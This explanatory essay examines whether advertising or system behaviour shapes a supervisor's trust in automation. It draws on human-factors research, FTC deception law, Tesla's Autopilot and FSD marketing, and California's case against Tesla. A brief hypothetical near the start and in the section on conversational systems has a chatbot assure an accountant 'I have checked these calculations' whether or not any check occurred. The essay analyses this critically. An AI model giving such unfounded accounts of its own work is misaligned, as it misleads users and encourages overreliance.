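# Who shapes a supervisor's trust in an AI system: the manufacturer's marketing or the system itself

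## Supervisors, trust and the legal meaning of advertising

Many automated systems do most of a task and leave a person to catch their mistakes. A driver watches the road while the car steers, and an accountant reads over a tax memo that a chatbot drafted. How closely they check depends partly on what they have heard about the system. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, treat this as a question about trust. Consumer law approaches it through the claims that sellers make about their products.

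A driver sees an advertisement in which a car rounds a motorway bend with nobody's hands on the wheel, believes it, and buys the car. Some weeks later, the driver looks down at a phone for longer than is safe. The manufacturer made the same claim to every viewer, and the driver saw it before the first trip. By contrast, an accountant asks a chatbot whether the figures in a memo are right, and its reply includes the sentence "I have checked these calculations and they are correct." The chatbot, not the marketing department, produced that sentence, in answer to the accountant's doubt and while the accountant was deciding whether to redo the sums.

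### Supervisors and overreliance

A supervisor, as the term is used here, is a person responsible for checking an automated system's work and stepping in when it errs. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises it, watches for hazards and responds to them, and intervenes as necessary, because the system cannot recognise or respond to some events on the road. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within its limits, and the person need only be ready to take over. Someone who treats a Level 2 car as a Level 3 car stops watching for hazards that the system may miss.

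SAE International also advises against the words "self-driving" and "autonomous", which people apply loosely to systems that need a driver. (The name of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, raises a similar worry.)

The standard covers only road vehicles, but AI companies give their users much the same supervisory role in the small print. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American policy research centre, collected examples in a 2026 comment to regulators. OpenAI warns in its terms of use that outputs "may not always be accurate" and asks users to evaluate them. Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on outputs without independently confirming them.

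Overreliance means accepting a system's output, or leaving its actions unchecked, more often than its reliability justifies. How much checking is justified depends on how much harm an error does as well as how often errors occur. If checking a figure takes the accountant one minute, correcting a wrong one later takes ten hours, and a check always catches the mistake, then checking saves time on average whenever more than one figure in 600 is wrong. The accountant should therefore check every figure even from a chatbot that gets 99 in 100 right. The error rate that justifies checking is higher for film recommendations, where errors do little harm, and much lower for steering at seventy miles an hour.

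*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later researchers still take as their starting point, describes cases of people trusting automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

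Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that usually rises and falls with trust, but workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can also affect it. An accountant with a deadline in ten minutes may send off a memo without trusting it. So a survey showing that an advertisement raised people's trust is only indirect evidence that they will watch the road less.

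Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. A single overall level of trust is rarely enough, because systems are better at some things than others. A driver may be right to trust lane-keeping on a dry motorway and wrong to trust it through roadworks. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that tracks such differences between functions. More trust is therefore not always better, although Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, complain that some researchers still aim for as much of it as possible, whatever the technology.

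### Trust before use and trust learned in use

People trust or distrust systems they have never used. Lee and See trace this early trust to experience of similar situations, reputation and gossip. They borrow an example from research on organisations, in which people trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession. In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir introduced the usual terms for distinguishing this early trust from trust formed during use. As Kraus et al. (2019) summarise their model in *The more you know*, "initial learned trust" is a person's evaluation of a system from knowledge gained before using it, and "dynamic learned trust" builds up from experience with the system during use. This section uses the plainer terms "trust before use" and "trust learned in use". The model also includes a person's general tendency to trust and the circumstances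 of the moment. Kraus et al. name marketing and advertisements among the sources of information that set expectations before use.

Some evidence suggests that a brand name alone can affect trust before use. In *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023) asked 206 Japanese drivers to imagine that each of nine car brands sold a fully automated car that needed no supervision. No such car was on the market, so the drivers could not answer from experience. Drivers who trusted a brand more also trusted its imaginary car more, with a correlation of 0.65, and trust in the car differed between brands. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same drivers filled in both questionnaires one after the other, and liking a brand could easily have influenced both sets of answers. The paper also cites an earlier study that found no effect of brand reputation on trust.

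Using a system then changes a supervisor's trust in it, though unevenly. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 drivers read the manual for adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Although they had read the manual, limitations they never met on the road dropped out of their understanding of the system. This suggests that a written warning may not be enough to keep supervisors alert. Walker and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure experience by the variety of situations a driver has met, since a driver learns very little about roadworks from a thousand uneventful miles on the same motorway.

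What people hear about a system beforehand can also change how a failure affects their trust. Kraus et al. put people in a driving simulator with a highly automated car and had the system malfunction. Trust fell, then recovered as the car went on driving without error. Participants who had learned in advance why malfunctions happen and what the car would do did not show this temporary fall. The information they received was accurate, and the experiment did not test whether an exaggerated advertisement would protect trust in the same way.

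*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* cites a meta-analysis in which the factors most strongly associated with trust in robots were the robot's own characteristics and performance. This gives some support to the view that the system's behaviour matters most in the end. But a supervisor learns from performance only where mistakes show up. If a system fails once in ten thousand miles, most drivers will go a long time without seeing a failure, and until they do, both the advertising and their own experience will suggest that the system is reliable.

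### Systems that answer in words

A conversational system is an AI system that answers in natural language and adapts each reply to what the user has said. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. The model builds a reply one fragment at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the whole conversation so far, including the user's phrasing and mood, and on background instructions from the company that the user normally doesn't see. Companies also update the models. So two accountants who submit the same memo can get different assurances about it, and so can one accountant who submits it twice. Many systems can run a calculation or a search before replying, so "I have checked" is sometimes true, but the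 sentence looks the same on the screen whether or not any check took place.

*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) applies Hoff and Bashir's layers of trust to chatbots, and the layers fit well up to a point. They sort trust by when it forms, which for a car roughly matches the kind of evidence behind it. Drivers hear the seller's claims first and see how the car performs later, although dashboards also display messages during use. A chatbot keeps making claims during use, mixed in with the performance they describe. The accountant's trust after a month is "learned in use" by any definition, yet much of it may have come from the chatbot's descriptions of its own work.

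According to Lee and See, trust in a system rests on its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). The statement "I have checked these calculations" is a claim about process. An accountant who reads it can see the figures but not the checking, and can test the claim only by redoing the checks, which the claim makes seem unnecessary. Lee and See also report research from 2001 on wording, in which software using phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive ones. Unlike a printed advertisement, a conversational system can change its tone from one user to the next.

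### Advertising and deceptive practices

In ordinary use, an advertisement is a statement made to promote a sale. American federal law has rules for advertising in that sense, but they are part of a wider prohibition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces the main statute, the Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 12 of the Act prohibits false advertisements likely to induce people to buy food, drugs, devices or cosmetics. Section 5, which covers cars, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without listing products or mentioning advertising.

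The Act does not define "deceptive". In October 1983 the Commission drew a definition from its past cases and set it out in a letter to Congress, the *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC (1983)), over the dissent of two commissioners. The test has three parts. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. The Commission judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

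In a hypothetical television advertisement for a car with partial driving automation, a man on a motorway lets go of the wheel and turns round to hand his daughter a drink. Large letters read "It drives. You relax." For three seconds, small grey type at the bottom of the screen reads "Driver must watch the road at all times."

The words "It drives" are an express claim, and the picture implies that the man can safely look away, which is false of any Level 2 car. The Commission considers the whole advertisement, including the images, and has to show only that it is likely to mislead viewers, not that it fooled anyone. The carmaker probably could not defend the claim by saying that the car does "drive" in the sense that it steers and controls its speed. Under the policy statement, a seller whose claim has two reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false.

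The grey type is a better defence, though still a weak one. The Commission warned that fine print may not correct a misleading claim, since reasonable people may take in only the headline. It once accepted that the body of a contest advertisement corrected a misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading the text. Television viewers have no such reason to read the grey type. A salesman's honest explanation later would not necessarily protect the carmaker either, if the deceptive advertisement brought the buyer in.

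The Commission does not protect consumers from every misunderstanding. Its stock example is the few people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But an advertisement can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. "You relax" on its own might pass as puffery, an obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. It is harder to excuse next to a picture of a driver facing backwards. The Commission would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so the case against the carmaker would be weaker if it showed its film only to automotive engineers. The same rule could count against the accountant, since a professional may be expected to know better.

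Materiality is the easiest part here, because the Commission presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material. The range of behaviour the term covers matters more for supervisors. One footnote in the policy statement quotes an earlier decision that ties materiality to the decision to purchase. The next adds that material information may affect other conduct, and cites a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. Owners who followed such instructions had already bought their cars. Similarly, a man who has owned the invented car for a year might see the advertisement and start turning round to talk to his daughter. He has bought nothing because of the advertisement, but it has changed his conduct in a way that could kill someone.

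The accountant had also paid for the chatbot before the sentence about checking appeared, so it would be a stretch to call that sentence an advertisement. It looks much more like a representation, which is all that the first part of the test requires, though someone would still have to show that the company is answerable for it. The Constitution also limits the test's reach. When the FTC (2016) restated the test in a later policy statement, it confined that statement to commercial speech, which is speech that proposes a transaction, such as advertising, and has weaker protection under the First Amendment.

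## Tesla's Autopilot: what the name, the advertising and the car itself taught drivers

Tesla sells two systems that steer a car and control its speed. Standard Autopilot does this on motorways. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, also handles ordinary streets, including turns and junctions. Tesla gave selected owners a test version, FSD Beta, in October 2020, and now calls the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Autopilot and FSD are both partial driving automation, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

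Critics tend to blame Tesla's publicity when drivers stop watching the road, but drivers may have stopped because the cars drove well for so many miles. These explanations are hard to separate because most Tesla buyers have probably heard of Autopilot before they first switch it on.

### What Tesla told the public and what it told drivers

Tesla's instructions to drivers are strict. The company describes Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature" in the user manual, as the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) pointed out in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Tesla also emailed early FSD Beta users to warn them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that they should not become complacent. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reproduces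 the email.

Tesla was much less careful in its public statements. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, complained about a page on the company's website. Tesla acknowledged there that unsupervised driving would have to wait for better reliability and regulators' approval. Next to this it showed a video of a man on local roads with his hands on his knees, and told viewers that he was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. ABC News reported the complaint in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive themselves*.

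NHTSA also objected to Tesla's social media posts. On 11 April 2024 the company had reposted a story about a man who used FSD to travel 13 miles to an emergency room during a heart attack. Another post showed a 50-minute drive home from a sporting event. According to KSL's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*, the regulator told Tesla that such posts "conflict with its stated messaging" and asked it to revisit them. Tesla replied that it tells drivers, in the manual and elsewhere, that the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant.

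The heart attack story may well be true, and the car may have saved the man's life. But someone having a heart attack can hardly supervise a car, so the story works as praise only if the car didn't need supervising. Tesla has kept telling such stories. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency* (2026) describes a driver with severe chest pain whose son remotely redirected the car to a hospital. Tesla added a disclaimer about heart attack symptoms.

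Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has mostly made predictions. Fortune (2020) noted that he and the company had often forecast that the software would eventually let a Tesla drive itself. In a June 2022 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Musk said that Tesla would be worth "basically zero" if it failed to solve full self-driving. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, cited two more recent statements by Tesla and its representatives in an email to the company. In the first, on 8 August 2025, they promised that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". In the second, two days later, they forecast fewer "nags", the alerts to pay attention.

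Tesla keeps improving its cars through software updates, so an owner who has heard several years of predictions about future software may find it hard to tell which have come true. The predictions could cause this confusion even if none of them misstated what the software could do at the time.

More recently, Tesla's leaders have cited safety statistics. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal drew on a Reuters investigation to challenge two of these figures (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla's finance chief had reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and Musk had displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". According to the senators, Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, then compared them with federal figures for tow-away crashes, many of which are much milder. They said it also compared its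 fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.

The senators' third objection concerns timing. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before, whereas NHTSA's reporting rules use thirty seconds. If a driver switched FSD off by grabbing the wheel eight seconds before hitting a barrier, Tesla would leave that crash out of its FSD total.

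No one could discover any of this from the driver's seat. Serious crashes are too rare for one driver's experience to test a claim like "10x safer", so a supervisor has to take somebody's word for it. (In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive.)

### What people infer from a name

Many people know a system's name long before they drive it. In 2018 IIHS, which American insurers fund, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone to find out what they would infer from a name alone. Interviewers asked each driver about two names, picked at random from five used for Level 2 systems then on sale: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, which Audi and Acura both used. Without mentioning the carmaker or describing the system, they asked whether it would be safe to do various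 things while using it.

IIHS reported that 48% of the people who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, against 3% for the other systems. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), the journal article on the survey, found that people were more likely to consider each behaviour safe with Autopilot than with any of the other four names, which differed much less from one another. About 800 people heard each name, so the gap of at least 15 points on hands-off driving is far too large to be sampling error. The nap figures are less certain, because 6% of 800 is about fifty people.

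The respondents believed roughly the opposite of what was true. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers for letting go of the wheel, because Cadillac instead used a camera to check where they were looking. Tesla, whose system sounded the most permissive, wanted drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

Teoh concludes that names influence what drivers think they can safely do. This seems right, but some respondents must have recognised Autopilot even without hearing the word "Tesla". By 2018 it had been in the news for years, partly because of fatal crashes. Their answers may reflect the name "Autopilot", the publicity around the car, or both.

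In an online survey reported in *What's in a Name* (Abraham, Seppelt and colleagues, 2017), people expected less automation from systems with "Cruise" in the name, presumably because ordinary cruise control has been around for decades. Even a cautious word like "Assist" confused people, who were unsure whether the system was assisting the driver or the driver was assisting the system.

Surveys like these are good evidence about newcomers but poor evidence about behaviour on the road, because few of Teoh's respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system. Someone who tells an interviewer that letting go of the wheel is safe takes no risk. If the same person bought a Tesla, they would get a manual, alerts whenever their hands left the wheel, and perhaps some frightening moments. People who buy Teslas also differ from people who answer telephone surveys. They may know more about the system,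 or they may be keener to let it drive. The 48% is therefore not an estimate of how many Autopilot users drive with their hands off the wheel.

### One car under two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) was a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity linked to American motoring clubs. Singer and Jenness recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system and put them in a Cadillac with Super Cruise. They covered the badges and gave the system one of two invented names. Half the drivers learned to use "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility, and the other half learned to use "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save. In each group, some drivers read a booklet, some watched a video, and some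 had a demonstration on the road.

Both versions were accurate and included the important safety information, but they differed in marketing style. The AutonoDrive booklet had a photograph of a smiling driver with both hands behind the head. In the AutonoDrive video, the narrator sounded energetic until he reached the system's limitations, which he read quickly and in a flat voice. The man who demonstrated AutonoDrive flung his hands away from the wheel and personally vouched for the system's reliability.

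After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly answered that they would have to pay attention to the road at all times. Yet the AutonoDrive group was more confident, on all eight questions about collisions, that the system would avoid one by itself, which it probably would not do in most of those situations. The group was also more confident on seven of eighteen questions about steering and speed, where chance alone would produce about one such difference, and more willing to eat or hold a phone while the system drove. People can know that they must supervise a system and still expect it to prevent a collision, so correct answers about supervision don't prove that a carmaker's warnings work.

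Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a motorway in Maryland, with a researcher in the passenger seat. About halfway, the system reached the end of its mapped area and handed back control, with a beep and a flashing red light but no advance notice.

| Measure | DriveAssist (limits stressed) | AutonoDrive (capabilities stressed) |
|---|---|---|
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
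| The same, across the whole drive | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, across the whole drive | 54% | 70% |
| Drivers who took more than five seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% |
| Drivers who knew afterwards that the system ignores cars alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Drivers who thought the name oversold the system | 11% | 42% |

Super Cruise allows hands-off driving, so the drivers who let go of the wheel were showing confidence in the system, not misusing it. The difference in slow reactions was not statistically significant. Researchers also ended some of the delays by telling the driver to take the wheel, and some drivers may have been waiting for that instruction. Because the name, the pictures and the tone all changed together, it is impossible to tell how much the name contributed.

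In the last row, over two-fifths of the AutonoDrive group thought the name was an exaggeration. Yet the group as a whole overestimated the system. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence even people who think the name exaggerates. That is possible, but they compare only group results, so the sceptics may have been the ones with accurate beliefs.

Singer and Jenness expected the drive to bring the two groups closer together. On collision avoidance it did, and the number of significant differences fell from eight to three. But the groups converged in the wrong direction, because the DriveAssist drivers became more confident on five of the eight questions while the AutonoDrive drivers' answers showed no significant change. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group believed that the car would slow down by itself for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high, and afterwards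 62% did. The car would not have slowed down, and little on the motorway could have shown the drivers whether it would. About 35 minutes of mostly smooth driving had given the DriveAssist group some of the overconfidence that the glossy material gave the AutonoDrive group.

Singer and Jenness describe an earlier study that had a different result. Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control: an accurate one, one that left out its problems, or one that added problems it did not have. The participants then drove three times in a simulator over six weeks. Their beliefs about the system became more accurate, and those who had read the description that left out its problems ended up trusting it least. Singer and Jenness think the results differed because their own participants rarely met a situation that could prove them wrong. If so, exaggeration lowers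 trust when drivers see the system fail early, but its effect can last a long time when they do not.

### What owners learned by driving

Owners have had far longer than 35 minutes to form a view. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) describes a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022), the report on the survey, describes these drivers more precisely as comfortable letting the system drive without having to watch the road.

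Autopilot came second to Super Cruise in the IIHS survey of owners, although Super Cruise had not stood out in the telephone survey. This counts against the name as the main cause, but less clearly against marketing in general, because Cadillac's television commercials showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. Super Cruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, which may teach them the same lesson more effectively than any commercial. IIHS thinks that design and marketing both contributed, but its survey cannot separate their effects from differences between the people who buy each car. For example, most of the Super Cruise owners were men over 50, and someone who wants to look away from the road may choose a hands-free car for that reason.

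Nordhoff and colleagues' interviews are better for following trust over time. In 2022 the researchers spoke to 103 Tesla users, who had used Autopilot for a little over two years on average. Drivers described becoming complacent over the months. They relaxed their hands, feet and eyes, and let their minds wander. Some hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car would detect hands on it, and some slept.

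FSD Beta had the opposite effect. It went wrong often enough that drivers had to stay alert all the time, which they found stressful and tiring. They watched it more closely than Autopilot, apparently because they had seen its mistakes, even though the name "Full Self-Driving" suggests a system that needs less supervision.

This is probably the best evidence that the software matters more than the label, but it has weaknesses. Tesla gave early access mainly to people with high safety scores and sent them that blunt email first. Driving on city streets is harder than driving on motorways with any system. Nordhoff and colleagues also recruited through Tesla forums and fan communities, and 91% of the people they interviewed were men.

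Drivers may need warnings more as a system improves, because good performance can tempt them to stop paying attention. In Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it’s making me dangerously complacent*, the writer has tested every version of Autopilot and FSD and corrected them more times than they can count. Yet version 14 drove so well that the writer felt this temptation, and blamed Tesla's marketing for encouraging it. One journalist's experience proves little, but a Tesla user interviewed in *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024) likewise describes growing more comfortable with more driving, despite having had to step in when the car felt unsafe.

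Drivers also can't see the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 until something goes wrong. In a 2018 guidance document, NHTSA warned that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system "may appear to be the same" to an average driver (quoted in Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Many miles without trouble are good evidence that the car usually copes, but not that it will warn the driver when it can't.

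So the claim that marketing, not the software, created drivers' trust looks too strong. Marketing can raise confidence before the first drive, and it may be the only source for claims that no driver can test, such as "10x safer". But most owners probably learn more from the car than from marketing about whether it will stay in its lane, and they infer too much from drives when nothing goes wrong.

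### What crash investigators found

Federal investigators have mostly criticised the car. In a 2017 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers, cited overreliance on Autopilot as a factor in a fatal crash. Singer and Jenness quote a separate comment by one board member, Christopher Hart, who worried that drivers might conclude from the name "that they need not pay any attention to the driving task".

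By 2019, IIHS had listed three fatal crashes, two in Florida and one in California, in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. In the California crash, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when his Model X drifted into a damaged motorway barrier in 2018. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, investigators blamed both gaps in the system's design and his overreliance on it.

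The NTSB has objected for years to Tesla's practice of checking drivers' attention by detecting their hands on the wheel. Marquette University Law School's *A Glimpse into Tesla’s New “Full Self Driving” Technology* (2022) summarises the board's view that this method is "plainly inadequate". NHTSA's engineering analysis of Autopilot similarly found that Tesla did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much of the driving the system did. Drivers could learn from using such a car that looking away had no consequences, whatever the manual's instructions.

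These findings don't rule out that advertising played a part. Investigators can often establish whether a driver was holding the wheel, but finding out why the driver trusted the car is much harder, especially if the driver is dead. The wreckage can't show whether an advertisement from three years earlier influenced the driver.

Misunderstanding does not explain every case either. In September 2026 a congressman, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the transportation secretary about an NBC News investigation that had found 43 videos of people who seemed to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. Some drivers told NBC that they had got round the camera that monitors them by covering it or wearing sunglasses, as the Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, in *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), recounts. Nobody covers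 the camera without knowing that they are supposed to be watching the road. These drivers understood the instruction and decided that the car could manage without them, or that the risk was worth it. Clearer advertising might not have changed their minds. (Videos that people post for attention also reveal nothing about how common the behaviour is, and a few may be staged.)

### Messages on the dashboard

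A car can influence its driver through words as well as through its driving. In October 2023 Tesla introduced a Driver Drowsiness Warning. If the driver seemed sleepy, the car sounded an alert and displayed a notice on the touchscreen (Morris, 2023, *Elon Musk is monitoring your yawns and blinks*). The manual's section on the feature, *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, tells drivers to stay alert and always pay attention to the road.

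In September 2025 a hacker who follows Tesla's software reported that version 2025.32.3 had two new messages, "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused" and "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" (CleanTechnica, 2025). They seemed to appear when a person was driving manually and the car picked up signs of trouble from the cabin camera or lane sensors. Other people had posted versions of the notification in use, so the text was apparently more than unused code (MobileSyrup, 2025).

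In the email citing the August statements, NHTSA's Topka also asked Tesla to reconcile the feature with its own manuals, in which it tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive when using FSD. She listed "encouragement of driver overreliance" among the agency's concerns, and worried that drivers would take the message to mean the car could drive safely without continuous monitoring. She asked for a reply by 30 September.

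There is fairly good evidence that the messages existed, but it is much less clear how many drivers saw them. A year later, Krishnamoorthi's office was still writing that Tesla had "reportedly" begun to display them. These accounts also don't show what drivers did next. Some may have switched on FSD and relaxed, while others may have ignored the message or stopped for coffee.

The lane-drift message is easier to defend than the drowsiness message. Krishnamoorthi himself distinguished between an alert driver who drifts once and a driver whom the car has already detected as drowsy. The drowsiness message did not tell the driver to stop and rest, and its promise that FSD would help them "stay focused" gets the psychology wrong. People are notoriously bad at passive vigilance, as Marquette University Law School notes in its account of the Tesla crashes. A tired driver who follows the advice stops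 steering, which requires some activity, and only watches the road, which makes it easier to fall asleep. Tesla might argue that a sleepy person who is going to drive home anyway is safer in a car that steers, and that could be true over the next mile or two.

These messages are partly marketing and partly the behaviour of the car. Tesla presumably wrote them, and they recommend one of its products. But unlike a billboard, they appear on the dashboard at a moment determined by monitoring the driver's face or steering, when the driver may be too tired to judge them well. The reported text is fixed, as in an advertisement, so a regulator can ask the company to justify a sentence, as Topka did, but a driver who doubts it can't ask the system how certain the claim is.

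## California's case against Tesla and the Benavides verdict

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can stop a company from selling cars in the state, because carmakers and dealers need its licence to do business. In 2022 it threatened to do this to Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Before that case ended, a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a 2019 death, and lawyers at the trial also argued about the name "Autopilot". Both cases tested whether a carmaker can be held legally responsible for trust that its own words helped create.

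### The accusations and the statutes

The DMV began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021. On 28 July 2022 it filed two "accusations", California's term for formal complaints against a licence holder. One concerned Tesla's licence to manufacture cars and the other its licence to sell them. The department alleged that Tesla had made statements that were "untrue or misleading, and not based on facts", according to KSL's *California regulator claims Tesla falsely advertised Autopilot, Full Self-Driving*.

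The case concerned two product names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and one sentence from Tesla's website (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, California DMV, 2025). From May 2021, Tesla wrote there that the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the department, cars with these features could not drive themselves when Tesla published the sentence and still could not in December 2025.

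The phrase "untrue or misleading" comes from section 11713 of the California Vehicle Code. It bars licensed carmakers and dealers from publishing a statement in any medium that they know, or would know with reasonable care, to be untrue or misleading. The department does not have to show that a buyer believed the statement or lost money because of it.

Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* mentions that California's legislature passed a more specific law while the case was pending. Since January 2023, section 24011.5 of the same code has barred carmakers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial driving automation feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. They must also give each buyer a separate notice describing what the feature does and its limits. The statements in the original accusations dated from 2021 and 2022, so the department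 needed the older, broader rule for those. A future case about a name should be simpler because the new law expressly covers names.

The DMV amended its accusations in November 2023. (Its press releases give this as the date of filing, which is why some accounts start the case a year late.)

### Tesla's defence

In its December 2023 reply, Tesla argued in part that the department had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016, and that by doing nothing it had given its "implicit approval of these brand names". The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) quotes the filing. Tesla has some cause to complain that the department objected only after the company had spent years building the brands in public, but the delay has no bearing on whether the names are accurate.

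Tesla also argued that the First Amendment protected its advertising. The Supreme Court has held since 1980 that the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, so Tesla still had to show that the names did not mislead. In July 2025 the company added that the Seventh Amendment entitled it to a jury (*Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising*, Daily Journal, 2025). The Supreme Court has never applied that right to state proceedings.

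The company's warnings gave it a better argument. Its lawyers accused the department of taking the marketing out of context and ignoring Tesla's disclosures, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026) quotes Tesla's later claim that it was "impossible to buy a Tesla" with either feature without seeing clear and repeated statements that the car was not autonomous. This may well be true. If so, it is good evidence that buyers knew they were supposed to watch the road, but weaker evidence that they judged the car's abilities correctly. In the AAA Foundation's experiment with a renamed Cadillac, drivers who knew they had to watch the road still expected too much of the car.

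Finally, Tesla called the term "self-driving" "aspirational" rather than deceptive, WardsAuto reported. On this account the name described where the product was heading.

### Judge Cox's reasoning

Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge at the state's Office of Administrative Hearings, heard the case. Judges there take evidence in disputes between agencies and the people they license. Cox refused to dismiss the accusations in June 2024, held a five-day hearing on 21–25 July 2025, and issued a proposed decision on 20 November. It was only a proposal because the DMV, which had accused Tesla, also made the final decision, subject to review by the courts. This arrangement is common in American administrative law, but it gives Tesla an understandable reason to want a court to review the result.

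Cox treated the two names differently, judging by the passages Electrek quotes. Tesla had long maintained that "Autopilot" refers to the system in an aircraft, which does most of the flying while a pilot stays in charge. Cox accepted that the word was not "unambiguously false", but said a reasonable person could also take it to mean, falsely, that the car did not need their constant, undivided attention. Cox placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers while keeping "some level of deniability about the intended meaning".

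This is close to the FTC's rule on claims with two reasonable meanings, so a technically correct definition is a weak defence. The passage about deniability is harsher than it needed to be, since it presents the ambiguity as deliberate on Tesla's part. Under section 11713, it would have been enough that Tesla should have known its claims were misleading.

Judge Cox found "Full Self-Driving" easier to assess, calling the name "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take it literally. Tesla also said that the sentence about trips with no action from the driver described a future intention, but Cox pointed out that the company had written it in the present tense.

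There was less evidence about what consumers thought. Tesla complained afterwards that the department had called no consumer witnesses and had "relied almost entirely on the testimony of a single law professor", according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). Cox did consider surveys, including one from Tesla's own polling expert. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that it found about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. Electrek is a severe critic of Tesla's marketing, and "partly confused" could include many buyers who were only mildly uncertain. But a poll that Tesla commissioned for its defence is unlikely to have exaggerated the problem, and a third is a large share when the mistake could be fatal.

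Judge Cox considered ordering Tesla to repay customers but decided against it because nobody had quantified their losses. Cox instead proposed suspending both of the company's licences for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian". Cox replied that without such a penalty there was no reason to believe the company would stop.
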